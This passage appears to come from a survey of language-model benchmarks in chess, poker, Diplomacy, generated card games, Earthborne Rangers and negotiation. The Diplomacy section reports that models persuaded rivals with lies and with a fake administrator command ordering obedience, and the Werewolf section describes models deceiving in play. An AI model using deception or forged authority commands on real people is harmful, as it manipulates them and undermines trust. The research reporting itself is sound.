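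Each model gave one move per position, and its score was the number of centipawns it lost compared with the position before the move, capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. On average, GPT-3.5 lost 808, GPT-4o lost 540 and GPT-5, on its minimal thinking budget, lost 464. The gains depended heavily on the kind of position.

| Fall in average loss | Familiar | Unusual | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
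| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 71% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 70% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-5, minimal to moderate reasoning | 77% | 85% | 65% |

An estimated four-fifths of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from fewer illegal moves. GPT-4o gave illegal moves in 41.5% of positions, which accounts for 415 of its 540 points of loss. For GPT-5 the rate was 33.8%, or 338 points out of 464. Each model lost about 125 points on legal moves, but GPT-5 made more of them, so the average loss per legal move fell only from about 215 to 190. In the scrambled positions, none of the three models chose better than random even when its move was legal.

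Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing where memory can't help, and that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers. The first conclusion holds for models that answer with little or no reasoning. The second, which rests on ratios, is harder to accept. Moderate reasoning raised the ratio of GPT-5's loss in scrambled positions to its loss in familiar ones from 16 to 25. But it also cut the loss in scrambled positions from about 846 to 299, a far larger drop than two generations of chat models had achieved. If reasoning only improved recall, it probably would not help so much in positions that nobody has analysed.

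An average loss of 299 is still about a knight or bishop per move. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the scrambled positions may be harder as well as less familiar, but a chess engine that had learned only by playing itself lost no more than 54 on average in any of the three groups. Their strongest evidence is the rise in illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini 3 Flash, on its lowest reasoning setting, went from 0.2% illegal moves in familiar positions to 51.6% in scrambled ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking went from 2.2% to 72.0%. Some of Claude's failures were errors in notation rather than in chess. Across all positions, 14.4% of its answers were not in valid notation, and these made up nearly half of the answers counted as illegal.

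### Game Arena and Werewolf

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science website that Google owns, run a public competition called Game Arena in which models play each other. It opened with chess in 2025. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported that o3 won the exhibition tournament against seven other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. A separate ranking was based on more than 40 games between each pair of models, which received text input and had no tools.

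*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest chess ratings, well above the Gemini 2.5 models. They also led in Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and lie to avoid suspicion, while the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Kelly credits the Gemini models with noticing when players' votes contradicted their public statements and using this to persuade teammates. Werewolf is a useful addition because models have to both deceive and detect deception, but the ratings are not calibrated against human players, so a model could lead because the others lie badly.

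Google helps to run the competition that its own models lead, but in chess this isn't a concern because other rankings agree. ChessBench LLM also rates the Gemini 3 models above everything that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by February 2026. On 31 March, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had entered Game Arena's Four in a Row ranking in first place, 199 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Four weeks later, Doroshenko listed another chess leaderboard, where Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 265 entries with a score of 1869.

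### Why poker players have to bluff

A chess player loses nothing by announcing the next move if it is the best one. This isn't true in poker, because predictable play reveals a player's hidden cards. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and Ann can either bet another 100 or check (bet nothing). Her hand is equally likely to win or lose against Bob's, and only she knows which.

- If Ann bets only her winning hands, Bob learns to fold whenever she bets. She wins the 100 chips half the time, an average of 50.
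- If she bets every hand, Bob learns to call every time. She wins 200 half the time and loses 100 half the time, which is again an average of 50.
- If she bets all her winning hands and a random half of her losing ones, a third of her bets are bluffs. Bob's average result from calling is 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0, the same as from folding. Ann now averages 75, whatever he does.

A mixed strategy randomises between options in fixed proportions. In this example, it earns Ann half as much again as either predictable plan, provided she uses the right proportions. Bob should always fold if she bluffs too rarely and always call if she bluffs too often. As in rock-paper-scissors, though, a player loses nothing by getting the proportions wrong against an opponent who sticks to an equilibrium strategy.

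### General models against a poker solver

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program from their own poker-training company that approximates equilibrium play. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. They measured results in big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Luck dominates short poker matches, so they used a statistical correction that removes much of its effect and gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands.

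*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same opponent, with and without written advice. The software works out facts about the situation, such as how strong the hand is and what the earlier betting implies. It then selects relevant passages from a guide by expert players and limits the model to a few sensible actions. It does not calculate an equilibrium during play.

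| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with written guidance | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with written guidance | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
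| Guidance rules alone, no language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion | −19.4 ± 4.1 |

GPT-4 did much worse than a player who folds every hand, and GPT-4o did about the same as that player. Since then, OpenAI's models have cut their losses by about four-fifths and now lose about as much as Slumbot did. The differences among GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are small enough to be noise. For scale, Provost and colleagues say strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but that presumably refers to games against other people, so it doesn't show how a professional would do in this test.

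The models improved partly because they read their cards more accurately. GPT-4 sometimes misread its hand completely. GPT-5.3 still misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits, and the error persisted until the hand ended. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and reasoned as if it had a king and a queen with no pair. Provost and colleagues think that such errors explain only part of the remaining gap.

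The table also overstates the models' skill, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents and so never exploits a model that mixes its actions in the wrong proportions. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only when it held one of the very best hands, which a clever opponent would soon notice. Provost and colleagues expect all the models to be highly exploitable for this reason, but they did not measure how exploitable. *GENSTRAT* found little to exploit in the strongest models' betting, but no-limit poker has far more situations in which an opponent can exploit a habit.

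The written guidance more than halved the losses of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rules alone did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did much better than either. Li and colleagues argue that the models have already learned the relevant poker concepts but often apply the wrong one. The result fits that explanation, but the software also reads the cards for the model and removes bad options. Both would help even a model with no deeper understanding, and the experiment did not test them separately.

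Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, found a similar gap between words and actions in older and smaller models. Qwen2.5-3B correctly explained that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak when the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. All eight models tested lost to a program that plays an equilibrium strategy in Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, though GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o beat two weaker programs that had learned by trial and error. Each match lasted only 100 games, so small differences in the results could be due to chance.

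Dai and colleagues first tried training a model on expert reasoning. Its explanations sounded more professional, but it still played worse than the programs. They then taught it to call a poker solver, a program that computes equilibrium actions, and report that it played better than any of the alternatives they tried. A model that consults a solver at the right times may be enough for someone who wants an adviser, but its results are a poor measure of its own judgement because the solver picks the action. The approach also works only where a solver exists, and there is none for wars or mergers.

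Language models look stronger at poker when they play each other. Doroshenko reported that Claude Opus 4.6 entered Game Arena's two-player poker leaderboard in second place in March 2026, winning about 32 big blinds per 100 hands. But it lost 20 big blinds per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1131.8, which only measures its play relative to the other models.

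### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players command armies and fleets and compete for supply centres, the territories that support those forces. Before each round of movement they negotiate, usually in private, but no promise is binding. Everyone's orders then take effect at once. A unit can rarely dislodge another without support, so players need allies and must judge when an ally is about to betray them.

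Meta's Cicero reached human-level play at Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with separate planning algorithms, and Meta trained it on records of human games. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and less through better communication (cited in Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*). Meta built Cicero for this one game, so its success is weak evidence of what a general model can do.

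Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets general models play Diplomacy without special training. It describes the board in text, including the nearest enemy units and unclaimed supply centres, and lists every legal order. Each model keeps a private diary and a record of which players are friends or enemies. In the benchmark, the model under test always played France, and copies of Devstral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, which ended no later than the game year 1925.

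The score is the sum of the last year France was still in the game, the supply centres it held then, and, for a win, the number of years left until 1925. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the two highest averages, and the models with 24 billion parameters had the lowest. The scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

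Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. After an invalid order, the harness prompts the model again and, if that fails, keeps the unit where it is. This penalty is milder than in chess, where a second illegal move can lose the game. But a model that gives many invalid orders would still look passive and weak, even if its plans were good.

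In games with negotiation, o3 beat Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). When Duffy and colleagues ran the games without negotiation, the lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). They had noticed that the other players stayed friendly to o3 even as its army grew, and they suggest that this friendship limited o3's gains because o3 tended not to take territory from allies. If they are right, o3 was the better tactician, and the games with negotiation understated its skill. The evidence is thin, with only 20 games per model, and they did not test whether the difference between the two leads was statistically significant.

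In a separate experiment on persuasion, a model played Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1 mini achieved almost nothing with ordinary arguments. A fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey, succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. Mistral Small played all the recipients, and people would be unlikely to fall for the fake command.

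The weak opponents limit the main benchmark too. Cicero played well against people, whereas o3's score measures how well it can beat six copies of a small model. Prompts also made a large difference. The small models wasted many turns ordering units to hold their positions, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. Mistral Small's share of hold orders then fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine.

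## Newly generated and unfamiliar games

A model that plays chess or poker well may be recalling published analysis, but it can't do that in a game that a computer has just generated. General ideas still carry over, such as the need to bluff sometimes. Shadarevian and colleagues, who built the game generator GENSTRAT, count using such ideas as part of the skill they want to measure. Generating games also helps with saturation, because researchers can make harder ones once the best models have mastered the old ones.

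### How GENSTRAT makes a game

GENSTRAT produces two-player, zero-sum card games with hidden cards and betting. The program starts with a plan of the phases, such as betting rounds, auctions and rounds of simultaneous choices. It then draws the details at random, including the deck, hand size, betting order, scoring and the conditions under which play branches. Each component comes with a passage explaining its rules, and the program joins these passages into a rulebook.

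Many random combinations make bad games, so the program simulates 2,000 deals of each candidate with players who move at random. It rejects a game if:

- the players make more than ten moves each on average
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner
- more than 40% of the branching conditions are almost always true or almost always false
- more than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals
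- the rulebook contains a branch that play can never reach.

Only 2,000 of the 12,351 candidate games passed. Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 of those 2,000 for the benchmark, each time adding the game that differed most from those already in the set. They then measured each game on five axes of complexity, using simple programmed players and no language models.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
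| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison depends on who the opponent is |
| Private information | How much a player gains by taking their own cards into account when planning |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing a neighbouring action, such as a slightly larger bet |

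Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. To measure it, the software tries every action in a situation under many combinations of unseen cards and later play, and splits the variance in the payoffs into three parts:

V(total) = V(action) + V(luck) + V(interaction)

V(action) is the variance that comes from some actions being better on average, and V(luck) is the variance that comes from some futures being better whatever the player does. V(interaction) measures how much the difference between actions changes from one future to another. The score is V(interaction) divided by V(total), averaged over the decisions in a game. Suppose a player guesses the side of a hidden coin and wins or loses one chip. Both guesses are worth zero on average, and neither side of the coin favors the player. All the variance is therefore interaction, and the score is 1, the maximum, even though the player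 has nothing to plan. A high score can thus come from hidden cards as well as from a need to think ahead.

### One game in detail

Game number 4643 has an eight-card deck made up of the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards. Certain hands, such as three clubs for Alice, let a player look at one of the other player's cards. In the first betting round, a player may bet any amount up to their remaining chips.

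If the game reaches a second round, each player may first peek at one of the other's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Both then draw a card and play a round of 1-chip bets. The last steps are a round of simultaneous choices if anyone holds a pair, and an optional swap of random cards if Alice holds a king. The hand with the higher score takes the pot. A hand's score is the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

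Poker habits are a poor guide here. A king is worth 13 − 3 = 10, no more than a 10, and a pair of jacks (25) beats a pair of queens (24). A player who looks ahead will also skip the peek before the second round, because it risks a chip for information they will soon have anyway. Once both players have drawn, the deck is empty, so each can work out the other's four cards by elimination before having to bet again.

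### Twelve models and 40,412 matches

In each pairing, two models play a deal and then play it again with the seats swapped, so that neither benefits from a better seat or better cards. Each meeting yields a margin, which is the chips one model gains minus the chips the other gains. The rating system looks for the set of ratings, summing to zero, that best predicts these margins:

expected margin = rating of model A − rating of model B

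GPT-6 Astra's rating of +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B's rating of −2.56 imply a margin of 3.28 per deal. Each chip Astra wins from Llama adds two to the margin, because Astra gains one and Llama loses one, so Astra should win about 1.6 chips per deal.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | September |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | April–May |
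| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | September |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | April–May |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | April–May |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | September |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | April–May |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | April–May |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | April–May |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | April–May |
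| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | April–May |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | April–May |

Newer models generally do better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the September models are not measurably stronger than the best spring models. GPT-6 Astra's interval contains GPT-5.4's, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the same rating as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The September models met only three to five opponents each, so their ratings may be too noisy to show a modest improvement. Size also matters, since the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is well behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

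Rule-breaking explains almost none of these differences. The software lists the legal actions at every turn and plays a random one if it can't read a model's reply, which was necessary on at most 0.33% of any model's moves. Simple arithmetic errors may explain part of the gap between the bottom and the middle of the table, because weaker models lost mostly on basic hand strength, and judging a hand in a game like number 4643 requires adding up its score correctly under an unusual rule.

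### Hard games and perfect play

The gap between the top and bottom models in the table is 3.3 chips. On the eight hardest games it is 5.6 chips, 1.7 times as large. This comparison is slightly circular, because Shadarevian and colleagues defined "hardest" by weighting the five axes according to how well they separated the models. When they chose the eight games by temporal contingency alone, without using any results, the gap was still 5.2 chips. Higher stakes account for part of the increase, and adjusting for them reduces the ratio from 1.7 to 1.35. The top six models' intervals overlap even on the hardest games, so these games show more clearly how far behind the weak models are but don't establish which strong model is best.

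GPT-6 Astra outperformed the other models in the games with a known equilibrium. As a group, the frontier models broke even against equilibrium play. Shadarevian and colleagues also graded 66,306 individual decisions by regret. The share of the frontier models' decisions with zero regret fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, while the weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.1% overall and at least 98.6% in every third. The figures for the hardest third are less certain because they come from only two games. Zero regret is also a lenient standard, since a model can meet it without randomising in the right proportions.

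Models probably play better when they think more. In 260 comparisons on identical deals, each of four models won more chips at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.53 chips per game. Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model rate 9,778 written explanations of moves. More planning ahead in the explanations was associated with better results in games with high temporal contingency, but more reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results in games where the opponent mattered more.

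### Opponents whose strategy is known

A further experiment tested whether models can use information about an opponent. Three of the models wrote complete programs for playing 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the program's strategy printed after the rules. On five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, which they scored as 1 and 0 respectively.

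| | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models responded almost perfectly when they knew the opponent's plan, and knowing it improved results by about 0.7 chips per game on average. Without that knowledge they had little chance to work the plan out, because every GENSTRAT match is a single deal, and models have no memory of earlier deals and do not know whom they are playing. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model plays from stated rules against an unknown opponent, but not whether it would find and exploit a rival's habits over a long contest.

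### Whether the ranking carries over

The 50 games resemble one another, so a model might do well on them just by being good at betting games. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the results of ten newly generated games before anyone played them. The predicted and actual orders of the models had a rank correlation of 0.96. On ten generated games without betting, the correlation was 0.83.

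They also used the same software to build six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. Ten models ranked much the same in each game as on the original benchmark, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.88. The correlation for the six games combined was 0.95. The negotiation is the most useful addition for judging advisers, because both sides can gain from a deal, unlike in a betting game.

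Performance on the benchmark and the new games was still correlated after controlling for general ability, using scores on LMArena (the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena) as a rough measure. The control matters because general ability alone could produce a correlation. If the benchmark and the new games each had a correlation of 0.8 with LMArena scores, for example, general ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. The partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after removing this shared part, was 0.90, so models that were better at the betting games than their LMArena scores would suggest were usually better at the new games too. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also an imperfect control, since people may vote for a pleasant style as well as for good reasoning.

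This is fairly good evidence that models have a general skill at short two-player games with clear rules. How much a game resembled well-known small versions of poker did not predict how closely it reproduced the ranking, which is evidence against the idea that models relied on poker theory. But all the games came from one piece of software, which had some faults. For instance, 12 rulebooks misstated when a hidden cost is deducted. Rerunning the games with corrections moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

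### A long game played many times

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with experience, which GENSTRAT does not. Earthborne Rangers is a fairly obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes missions, mostly by playing cards. In Epoch AI's version, each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story, has 21 objectives, and takes an experienced person two to four hours. There is no opponent, so the game tests planning and learning but not reasoning about a rival.

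In Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), each model played the game 10 or 30 times in a row and was told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could keep notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started from a higher level. This gain between generations was uncertain, because GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

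The models' main tactical weakness was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a 24-card deck that loses one card per round in normal play and f more to fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
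| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They often pursued an objective before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue, and they kept doing so with repeated play.

The models also experimented too little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Of the 32 broad types of deck, each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some models used no other type. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

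Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. Later in July, Epoch AI replaced it with a guide that recommended a specific deck and gave explicit steps to follow, which had a larger effect. The original result therefore understated how much the models could gain from good advice, although the new guide leaves less strategy for them to work out.

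### Human scores and newer models

The expert score of 20 out of 21 in the launch report came from one player's recollection of a recent playthrough. Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under conditions close to the models', with up to ten playthroughs and 60 hours each. It offered them a bonus for scoring 10 or more, which it labelled "better than AI". Two dropped out early. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. The recruits came from the benchmark creators' networks and had varying experience, so their average is only a rough guide to how well people in general would do.

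That label was soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found a way to avoid most of the game's fatigue and travel problems with one card. It scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and the best human player had also relied on it. Epoch AI called the approach legitimate but banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single trick. For someone choosing a strategic adviser, finding the trick counts in Astra's favour. Epoch AI reports that frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

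Models have also become better at learning from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score from two playthroughs without practice. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, several frontier models gained two to three objectives from practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is approximate because Epoch AI calculates human learning from each person's early and late scores. People knew that their early attempts wouldn't count, which may make their improvement look larger than it was.

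The harness also affects the scores. When the record of play becomes too long for a model to hold, software replaces it with a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives) when this happened more often, a difference as large as the gain from practice that most frontier models showed in October. The auditors, Generality Labs, thought the set-up failed to bring out the models' full learning ability, noting that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI accepted that its benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of that ability, but declined to force models to tidy their notes because it regards good note-taking as part of the skill.

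### Why strong play and weak learning can coexist

In the first half of 2026, the best models could break even against perfect play in a card game they had never seen, but they showed no measurable learning over 30 attempts at a board game. A GENSTRAT deal takes about ten moves per player at most, and the rulebook contains everything needed to calculate a good move. In Earthborne Rangers the rules are also available, but a model has to discover for itself which objectives count, try different decks, work out which of hundreds of earlier choices caused a good or bad result, and write that down in a form it can use later. The model itself doesn't change between playthroughs, so anything missing from its notes and summaries is lost.

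Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the models took too much fatigue in their first playthroughs as well as their last. They were therefore also worse at applying stated rules when the game was long and the consequences of a mistake built up slowly. In both tests, they did better when someone gave them the relevant knowledge, whether an opponent's strategy or a guide to the game. An adviser with these strengths and weaknesses would be most useful to a client who already had good information.

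Recent results suggest that the weakness is shrinking. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which players are scored partly on how few actions they need, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. Models are also getting better at long games. In Slay the Spire, a single-player video game, the player builds a deck over a long series of fights. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, found that frontier models had gone within months from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But Slay the Spire is much better known than Earthborne Rangers, so some of that progress may come from published advice.

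## Negotiation between models

In most of the games discussed so far, one player's gain is another's loss. In a negotiation both sides can gain, but only if they agree, so a model has to find terms the other side will accept and still keep a good share for itself. The cheapest way to test this skill is to have models bargain with each other, which researchers can repeat thousands of times.

### The first tests, 2023 to 2024

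*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of three bargaining games. In the first, a seller whose costs are 40 meets a buyer who will pay up to 60, and neither knows the other's limit. In the second, one player has $100 and must agree on a split with the other, or both get nothing. In the third, one player holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other holds 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each tries to increase their total. Every pairing of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played each game 60 times in each order of play.

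GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall. As a buyer it paid 41 on average, which gave it 19 of the 20 points of surplus. But the order of play could matter as much as the model. When GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 exchanged resources, whichever moved second won more than 70% of the games that had a winner. *PieArena* corrects its ratings for role and speaking order because of effects like this.

GPT-3.5 often failed to understand the task. In 20% of its buying and selling games, it misread its goal as selling for exactly 40, a price that would have earned it nothing. In one $100 game, it offered Claude 2.1 a trade of $30 for $10, and Claude accepted despite having no money to give. GPT-3.5's confusion could also hurt a stronger opponent, as when GPT-4 twice corrected an impossible proposal and then ended up offering most of its own money.

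GPT-4's mistakes were closer to bad judgement. When GPT-4 was the buyer and valued the object at about ten times the seller's costs, it answered the seller's opening price with a higher bid in 41% of games. Such a bid is dominated, in game theory terms, because accepting the seller's price gets the same object for less. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to meet in the middle and did so even without a reason to.

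GPT-4 also showed signs of relying on recall in the splitting game. In the standard form, one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4 accepted any positive amount, as theory recommends, and sometimes named the game in its reasoning. With one extra turn at the start, it tended to refuse low final offers, even though the player receiving the final offer faces the same choice as in the standard form.

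In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave models one or two issues to settle, such as the rent in a lease. Each side had private payoffs, and both got zero if they left any issue unsettled after ten rounds. The table shows how two OpenAI models performed against copies of themselves. The last column covers games in which both sides wanted the same thing and only had to discover that.

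| | Messages within the word limit | Average rounds | Agreements | Share of maximum payoff, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 6.3 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 9.6 | 28% | 99% |

GPT-4 followed instructions better and found better terms, but it often ran out of rounds. GPT-3.5 had the best overall results when different models faced each other, so following instructions better doesn't guarantee better bargaining. The GPT-4 figures are rough because the model's cost limited Davidson and colleagues to about 15 runs per game. A longer time limit might also have helped GPT-4. All the models struggled when the two sides cared most about different issues. Each side could have gained by giving way on the issue it cared less about, but their agreements were worth barely more than splitting every issue evenly.

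*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to six parties and five issues, adapting a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation. The parties discuss a construction project, and each has a secret score for every possible deal and a minimum score it must reach. After 24 rounds, the first party proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including two with a veto. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals pass, according to a later replication by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*.

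GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of its games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. Part of this gap arose because 19% of GPT-3.5's proposals fell below the proposer's own stated minimum, compared with 1.4% of GPT-4's.

### Newer models in the same games

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran NegotiationArena with six later models, using the original prompts, to find out whether better general reasoning had removed the earlier biases.

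Anchoring, the tendency of the first number in a negotiation to pull the outcome towards it, persisted in newer models. For GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the seller's opening price and the final price. Ríos and colleagues found 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rescaled prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 the buyer's limit, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable and can't show that the bias grew. The weakness is in the buyer, who could ignore the opening price, since opening high is good tactics for the seller if it works.

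The sellers also favoured round numbers. Their costs varied from 20 to 40, but their opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5. Ríos and colleagues think opponents could exploit this predictable habit. But a seller that opens at 50 whatever its costs reveals nothing about them.

Stronger models took more from weaker ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed how to divide $100 and needed GPT-4.1 mini's agreement, Gemini kept $83.35 on average. It was also the only model that tended to outperform its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

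Ríos and colleagues did not count misread goals or impossible trades, so their rerun can't show whether GPT-3.5's most basic faults have become less common since. Tests that give each side a firm limit are more informative on this question.

### Spending limits and gaps in capability

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a buyer and a seller haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost and only the buyer knows the budget. The prompts forbid the buyer to exceed the budget and the seller to sell below cost.

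| Share of negotiations | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |

Later OpenAI models overspent their budgets less often than GPT-3.5 and almost never sold below cost. But GPT-4o mini overspent less often than the newer GPT-4.1 and o3, so overspending did not fall steadily. Buyers still often made the mistake of bargaining less hard when they had more money. Their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

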